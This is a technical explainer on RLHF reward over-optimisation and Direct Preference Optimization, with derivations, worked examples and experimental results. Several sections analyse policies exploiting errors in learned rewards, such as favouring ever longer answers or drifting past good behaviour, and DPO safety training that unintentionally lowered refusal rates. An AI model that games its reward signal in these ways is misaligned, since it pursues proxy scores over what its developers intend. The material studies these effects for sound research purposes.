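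For small changes to a policy, reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, because reward rises in proportion to the change in probability while the divergence rises with the square of that change. Suppose a policy gives two responses even odds and one has a reward 1 higher. Moving that response's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward by 0.1 and produces a divergence of 0.02. Moving it to 0.7 instead doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. Bai and colleagues found roughly this square-root pattern through much of their training.

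Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will give higher scores to ever longer answers, even far past the length at which extra text helps. Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall, because they show that under simple assumptions noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model predicts but never makes it drop. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

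In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the KL penalty only made it stop sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the gibberish of 2019, because a policy with no penalty can reach good behaviour and then move past it. Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 and thought even that might be unnecessary. Their divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, and a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference for one response over another.

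KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model writes n responses, and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. The gold score for this method follows a different curve, d × (a − c × d), with its own constants. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 6, while reinforcement learning needs far more to achieve the same improvement. A policy can change a great deal in ways that do not affect the reward, so two methods at the same KL divergence may have exploited the reward model to different degrees.

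Another remedy is to collect fresh labels during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of c × d × ln k. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Bai and colleagues have more direct evidence. They updated their models roughly weekly with new comparisons, then ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from the later models.

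The gold model's choices were correct by definition, so these experiments measure only how badly a reward model approximates its labels. They would not have detected the copying summariser's problem, because its labels were misleading.

More labels also allow a policy to move further before it over-optimises, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. The paper's experiments, which used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of PPO, fit this form well, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model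 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO-style methods also over-optimise, even without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too.

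## The direct loss: how DPO removes the reward model

PPO searches by trial and error for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this search by using an exact formula for that policy. The formula contains a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute the policy from it directly. But it can be rearranged to give the reward for which a particular policy is best. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the loss that normally fits a reward model, so minimising the loss trains the policy itself.

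### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and let π be any probability distribution over the responses to it. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], summed over all responses y.

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, works through the solution one line at a time. Since r is the same as β ln exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

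J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β). However, those products do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, called the partition function Z(x), makes them one:

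Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The expression in square brackets equals Z(x) × π\*(y | x). Putting this in and taking ln Z(x) out of the sum gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the divergence from π\*. To see that a KL divergence is never negative, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Then, summing over the responses to which π gives some probability,

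−KL(π ‖ π\*) = Σ π × ln(π\*/π) ≤ Σ π × (π\*/π − 1) = Σ π\* − Σ π ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

Equality holds only if π and π\* are identical, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and it achieves J = β ln Z(x). The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to work going back to at least 2007.

Z(x) cannot be computed in practice because it sums a term for every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

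### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy favours A, the worst of them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reference probability × exp(r) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| β ln(π\*/π_ref), β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
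| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| β ln(π\*/π_ref), β = 0.5 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the three products sum to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by Z gives the best policy. Its expected reward is 1.35 and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.32, so J is 1.03, which equals ln Z. The reference policy itself has a J of 0.70. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so J is 0.39.

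The two sets of probabilities are enough to recover the reward differences. The logarithms of their ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are 1 apart, like the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Each reward is 1.03 higher than the corresponding logarithm, and this constant is β ln Z.

Halving β doubles every exponent, so the best policy moves further from the reference policy and gives C a probability of 0.80. The log-ratios are now 2 apart, and multiplying them by β = 0.5 still gives differences of 1.

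A response gains probability only if its reward is above β ln Z. At β = 1, B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7 but just below the threshold of 1.03, so B's probability falls slightly.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x).

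The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) is the same number for both and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln( π\*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β ln( π\*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) ).

The normalising term, which is impractical to compute, cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. DPO therefore cannot learn from a comparison between, say, a good poem and a bad program.

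The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy π in training and fits it to the recorded choices. For one pair, the DPO loss is

−ln σ( β ln( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β ln( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ).

This is the reward-model loss with β ln(π/π_ref), the implicit reward, in place of r. Computing it requires the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference policy. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy and −98 under the policy, and the rejected response has −120 and −121. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. Before training, when the two policies are identical, every pair has a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

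The implicit rewards look small because β is small. For the gap to reach 1 at β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Spread evenly over two 200-token responses, this requires only a rise of about 2.5% in the probability of each chosen token and a fall of about 2.5% for each rejected one.

The reference policy doesn't change, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. Ideally, the responses in the pairs come from the reference policy. If they come from a public dataset whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the chosen responses and use that as the reference policy.

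If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and every pair has many labels, minimising this loss leads to the same policy as RLHF would with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. The loss is then lowest when the predicted choice rates match the real ones. In the example, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% and C to A 88%. To match these rates, the implicit reward must rise by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. Because probabilities sum to one, only one policy meets this condition for a given β. At β = 1, its probabilities for A, B and C are again 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

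That policy need not favour the best response. At β = 5, the optimum in the example gives A 0.43, B 0.31 and C 0.26, so A, the worst response, is still the most probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the log-odds of one response over another under π\* are their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. For C over A this is −0.92 + 2/β, which is positive only if β is below about 2.2. Yang and colleagues argue that when the optimum still favours the worse response, DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives, because DPO goes on raising the chosen response relative to the reference policy. That seems to assume that everyone labels a given pair the same way. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, both methods stop at the same policy, and lowering β enough makes it favour C. The concern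 applies more to real datasets, in which most pairs have a single label.

### The gradient

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If u is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the slope of −ln σ(u) is −σ(−u). The gap depends on the parameters only through the policy's own log-probabilities, because those of the reference policy are constants. The gradient for one pair is therefore

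−β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇ ln π(chosen | x) − ∇ ln π(rejected | x) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the two rewards in the opposite order, but the version in its main text is correct.) The part in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the implicit rewards come to favour the chosen response by 2, the weight drops to 0.12, and if they favour the rejected response by 2, it rises to 0.88.

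The weight also makes training stop in the right place. Suppose a share p of people choose A over B, and let u be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. Labels for A push u up with weight σ(−u), and labels for B push it down with weight σ(u). The net push is

p × σ(−u) − (1 − p) × σ(u) = p − σ(u),

which is zero exactly when the predicted preference equals the real one. Without the weight, the net push would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If 73% of people choose A, this is 0.46 however large the gap already is, so it never stops.

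Rafailov and colleagues tried the unweighted version, a form of unlikelihood training. On Reddit posts, it produced a few words followed by "when" repeated scores of times. They attribute this to lowering the rejected response's probability without limit. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss by making a rejected response less likely, even when this damages the model's ability to write. Another possible reason is that the reference policy appears in the gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes everything that ties the new policy to the old one.

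The weight is only a partial safeguard because, when all the labels on a pair agree, p is 1 and the push to widen the gap never reaches zero, though it shrinks as the gap grows.

### No reward function is lost

A reward model can assign any score to any response. DPO can only express rewards of the form β ln(π/π_ref), but this rules out no preferences that a reward model could represent. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such a difference affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. They prove that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of DPO's form.

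Subtracting β ln Z(x) from any reward r gives an equivalent reward, because the amount subtracted depends only on the prompt. By the formula for the best policy, the new reward equals β ln(π\*/π_ref), so every class contains at least one reward of this form. If a class contained two such rewards, for policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), and π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) × exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sides must sum to one over the responses, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0, which makes the two rewards identical. In the example with β = 1, subtracting ln Z(x) turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which is DPO's member of their class.

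Rafailov and colleagues also use this subtraction to explain some of PPO's instability. The term β ln Z(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, but leaving it in the reward can make PPO's estimates of which way to adjust the policy very noisy. DPO's implicit reward needs no correction for this term, whereas RLHF systems remove it approximately, either with a value network, which is itself hard to train, or by subtracting the score of a human-written response.

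The theorem establishes which rewards a policy can express, but not how well training will find them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit reward comes from the probabilities of individual tokens. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on new responses, especially after paraphrasing or translation, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not change the reward of another with the same meaning, or may even lower it.

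An implicit reward can also be accurate when the policy is bad at producing what it rewards. In another of their experiments, a model learned to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the policy never wrote a correct route itself. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become, and a correct route can become many times more probable and still be extremely rare.

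### What the argument assumes

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends on four premises.

DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that the formula linking reward and policy does not need this assumption, which is used only to convert rewards into choice probabilities. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a larger model cannot compensate where the assumption fails. Even consistently ordered preferences can violate it. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. Given the first two figures, Bradley–Terry requires the third to be 88%. If all three pairs are equally common, the closest fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%.

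DPO depends on the preference pairs covering the responses that matter. Suppose the dataset for the three-response example compares only A and B. DPO then learns how much to favour B over A but nothing about C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0375, 0.0625 and 0.90, because the ratio of B to A is the same. In practice, C's probability depends on how the network generalises from the pairs it has. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that without sufficient coverage, DPO has no guarantee of doing well on the RLHF objective. Reinforcement learning has some protection because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples, including responses that nobody has compared.

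**The policy can take the form that the solution requires.** The proof allowed π to be any distribution over responses, but a real network has a limited number of parameters, so changing one response's probability changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example in which this does harm. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start with equal probabilities. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the first is usually preferred, so DPO raises its probability and lowers that of the second, which is the best response. With β = 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning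 on the correct reward would have moved the parameter the other way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF can do better when the policy is the weaker of the two models, but that DPO can do better when the reward model is weaker.

DPO assumes that the labels express the preference the developer wants to teach. It recovers whatever reward best explains the recorded choices. If labellers choose summaries that are easy to check, as they apparently did in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, DPO will recover a reward for being easy to check. RLHF has the same weakness, but it produces a separate reward model that a developer can test on chosen examples before training any policy. DPO's implicit reward exists only once the policy has been trained on the labels.

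### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

To check how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective, the researchers needed a task with a known reward. They gave GPT-2-large the first few words of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them positively. Pairing up four continuations for each of 25,000 openings produced 150,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preferred continuation in each pair. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, the researchers regularly measured each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own score instead of a learned reward.

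No policy can earn more true reward than π\* at the same divergence. In that last comparison, PPO had access to the true reward and still earned less of it than DPO, so it must have been far from the best policy for its own objective. This is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise. However, a program labelled every pair without error, so the experiment is not evidence about human preferences.

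For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used human comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Training a model to imitate the chosen summaries brought little improvement over the starting model. The researchers had hardly tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

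They then tested the same two policies on news articles, a kind of text that neither had seen in this training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use, but this extra data did not help it generalise here.

The remaining task was to answer a single message from a user, using preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat the dataset's own chosen responses, according to GPT-4. It did about as well as best-of-n sampling with 128 responses, while using a tiny fraction of the computation per answer. There was no useful comparison with PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to do better than one without that training.

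Since GPT-4 judged most of these results, the researchers checked it against 25 volunteers, mainly Stanford students. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 agreed with an individual volunteer about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other, roughly two-thirds of the time. It preferred DPO's summaries only 47% of the time when asked which summary covered the important points better, but 54% when the question also asked for no unnecessary detail. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it matched the volunteers better. That choice is reasonable, but a four-point gap between DPO and PPO is smaller than the seven-point effect of changing the question.

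GPT-4 could also be plainly wrong. One user in the conversation data asked what 7 plus 2 is. The dataset's chosen response was 11, while the DPO model correctly answered 9 and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 judged 11 to be correct.

The experiments show that DPO could match or beat the PPO implementations available to a university group in 2023, on small models and fairly simple tasks. A similar direct method, SLiC-HF, had appeared slightly earlier but never caught on. According to Lambert, other developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO, in particular a surprisingly low learning rate. They then applied it to far larger models, including Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course based on the same textbook, Lambert lists several models from 2025 that still use DPO as one stage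 of training. He thinks it can produce a good model but not the best one.

### What DPO left out of the 2017 method

DPO kept the Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 but dropped several other parts of their method. The largest omission is the continuing supply of new comparisons, which kept their agents from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and as the policy moves away from the reference policy, it produces more responses unlike any that people compared.

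However, the loss does not require the pairs to be fixed, so developers can alternate between collecting pairs and training on them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested this with a reward model in place of human judges. One policy trained on 77,000 existing pairs. Another started with 25,000 of those pairs and received the other 52,000 over three rounds of training. The second policy's average score from the reward model was 2.67, against 2.15 for the first.

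DPO also removes the three reward networks. It trains a single policy, so it has no comparable measure of where it is uncertain, and it usually starts from pairs that someone else has already chosen. Being unable to choose the pairs probably matters little, since choosing them brought no clear benefit in the earlier experiments. The loss of averaging across the networks may matter more, because averaging can cancel out errors that only one of them makes.

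Finally, DPO does not allow for random answers, whereas the 2017 method assumed that 10% of answers were random. The difference is greatest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the fitted reward is 5 higher for one response, but the other is labelled the winner. This pair has a weight of 0.99 in DPO and 0.11 under the 2017 formula. When the fitted rewards are equal, the weights are similar, at 0.50 and 0.45. A mislabelled pair therefore has close to the maximum influence on a DPO policy when the policy has already learned the right preference from other pairs.

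## What the direct loss does to the two answers' probabilities

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) for the chosen response and the log-ratio for the rejected one. Many different changes in the two probabilities give the same gap. In the earlier example, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −100 to −98 and the rejected response's fell from −120 to −121, which at β = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.55. If they instead fall to −105 and −128, the gap is again 3 and the loss is again 0.55, but the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

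### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The chosen response's probability can fall during DPO training, even though the gradient pushes it up. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If training could change each response's score separately, a small step would add some amount c to the chosen response's score and subtract c from the rejected one's. The chosen response's log-probability would change by c × (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)), which is always positive, where π is the model's probability for a response. But a network's responses share parameters, so pushing the rejected response down also pushes down others like it, which can include the chosen one.

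Razin and colleagues start with single-token responses. The network summarises the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the summary vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. DPO moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher score, regardless of its meaning.

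Suppose the chosen token is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and the two entries of each vector stand for agreement and emphasis. The direction is then (−1, 0) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, −1). With the token vectors held fixed, one step of size 1 has these effects:

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Change in score | −0.5 | −1.75 | +0.5 |
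| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Probability after | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.31 |

"No" is less negative than "Never", so the training step moves the model towards agreement and raises the probability of "Yes". The loss still falls because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 85 to about 300.

Razin and colleagues also found that the chosen answer's probability fell in real models. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such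 as a lower-case "yes".

For longer responses, let H⁺ be the sum of the network's summary vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The theory predicts more displacement when the score H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺ is high, which roughly means that the network represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

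Some of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most probable. Once the two responses diverge, training pushes down each later token of the rejected response and pushes nothing up at the same point in the text. Pushing a token down raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. One step of size 1 changes these to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002, so the second and third tokens lose probability although nobody rejected them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect" as lowering the probability of every response except the most probable one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes it to the downward push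 on rejected responses.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement does no harm if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues think this is often true in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. They tested a case where displacement matters more, training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

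DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on new prompts. A trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training lowered the probability of a response very similar to the one it was supposed to encourage. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with no refusals.

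Adding a term that rewards the probability of the chosen response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. A developer who builds pairs from a model's own responses, as is common, should therefore check how many pairs contain two responses of the same kind.

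### When one response always wins

DPO has another problem when all the labels on a pair agree. A reward gap of 5 predicts that people choose A over B 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%. If they choose A every time, a larger gap always fits better, so the best gap is infinite. The best policy's log-odds of A over B differ from the reference model's by the gap divided by β, so B's probability goes to zero whatever β is. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as the recorded preferences become more consistent.

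A small sample of labels can hide disagreement. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its reward model underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite. If the fitted rewards for A and B differ by 3 and β is 1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of only 20. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the odds this way, though stopping training early helps.

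They propose a different objective. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that a response beats an alternative, minus the KL penalty. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the win probability itself, minus the same penalty. For a dataset of pairs this gives the loss

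( ln( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − ln( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

Under IPO, the gap between the two responses' log-ratios has a finite target, 1/(2β), and going past it raises the loss. If the reference policy gives two responses even odds and one of them always wins, the target is 5 at β = 0.1 and the winner ends with a probability of 0.993. At β = 1 the target is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. DPO pushes the winner's probability towards 1 in both cases. When a share p of the labels favours one response, the gap that minimises the IPO loss is (2p − 1)/(2β). For p = 73% this is 0.23/β, compared with about 1/β under DPO, so for the same β IPO moves the policy less far from the reference even when people disagree.

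Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems with three or four possible responses, not on language models. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO converged on it at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. DPO also drove the probability of a response that never won to zero. Many responses in a large dataset appear only once, so responses that never win must be common.

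IPO does not prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not either probability by itself, and Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO too. IPO's finite target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still favour the rejected response. If the reference policy's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, reaching a target of 5 only narrows the gap to 3.

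### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is the most systematic test of over-optimisation in direct methods. It used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to compare DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin. Each method ran at seven values of β, giving seven KL budgets for how far the model could move from the reference policy. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

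For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with large budgets did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO moved less than the others at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly over-optimised at all. (This version of IPO has a target of 1/β, twice the original, so its values of β don't carry over to the formula above.)

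The researchers also found that some displacement is normal. Developers often first train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. The chosen responses must therefore lose log-probability on average as the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, win rates rose early in this decline and fell later.

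Because the loss hardly constrains responses outside the data, the same researchers tested where the lost probability goes. They trained a small network on a tree of possible sequences, using a single preference pair. All three losses moved much of the probability to a few sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

Training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop training, so a developer has to judge the model's responses. Within each model size, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no clear relation to the win rate. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, likewise found that the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks.

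### Length

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so long responses have more influence on the loss. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the probability of every token in both by 1% adds about 4 to the first log-ratio and 1 to the second. The gap grows by 3, even though the change does not distinguish good text from bad. If the rejected response is longer, lowering every token's probability by 1% also widens the gap, but makes the chosen response less likely. This fits an observation by Razin and colleagues that the pairs with the highest similarity scores often had a longer rejected response.

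People also tend to choose longer responses, and DPO can exaggerate this. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that responses kept getting longer during training even after the win rate stopped improving. In the Pythia experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is limited. Adding a length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, so length is only one of the features that DPO exploits. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that reducing the influence of length on the loss made responses 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

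### When the network cannot express the right policy

When no set of rewards fits every preference, the pairs that people compared most often influence the fit most. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can have this problem even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the network may be unable to express the right policy. Statisticians call such an estimator misspecified because the right answer lies outside the set it searches.

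In the three-response example from the previous section, DPO made the best response (the second) less probable when nearly all comparisons were between the first and third. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first and second, with β still 1, the best response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.51. It rises to 0.48 if all three pairs are equally common. DPO lowers the best response's probability only if the first-and-third pair is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. In all these cases, the labels are equally accurate and the reference policy covers every response.

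A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has shown how often trade-offs this stark arise at that scale. The general analysis is also an approximation for policies close to the reference, where β is large. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset an adjustable bonus to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty discourages bonuses that would change the policy RLHF aims for. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but Gopalan and colleagues were testing their own method, and the bonuses may help for reasons other than misspecification.

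### Variants of the loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token, so that long responses no longer count for more:

−ln σ( (β/length of chosen) × ln π(chosen | x) − (β/length of rejected) × ln π(rejected | x) − γ ).

The margin γ requires the chosen response to win by a set amount. *ORPO* (2024) also drops the reference policy and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is

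−ln π(chosen | x) − λ ln σ( ln odds(chosen) − ln odds(rejected) ),

where the odds are p/(1 − p), p is a response's length-adjusted probability and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term directly opposes displacement, and other variants add the same term to ordinary DPO.

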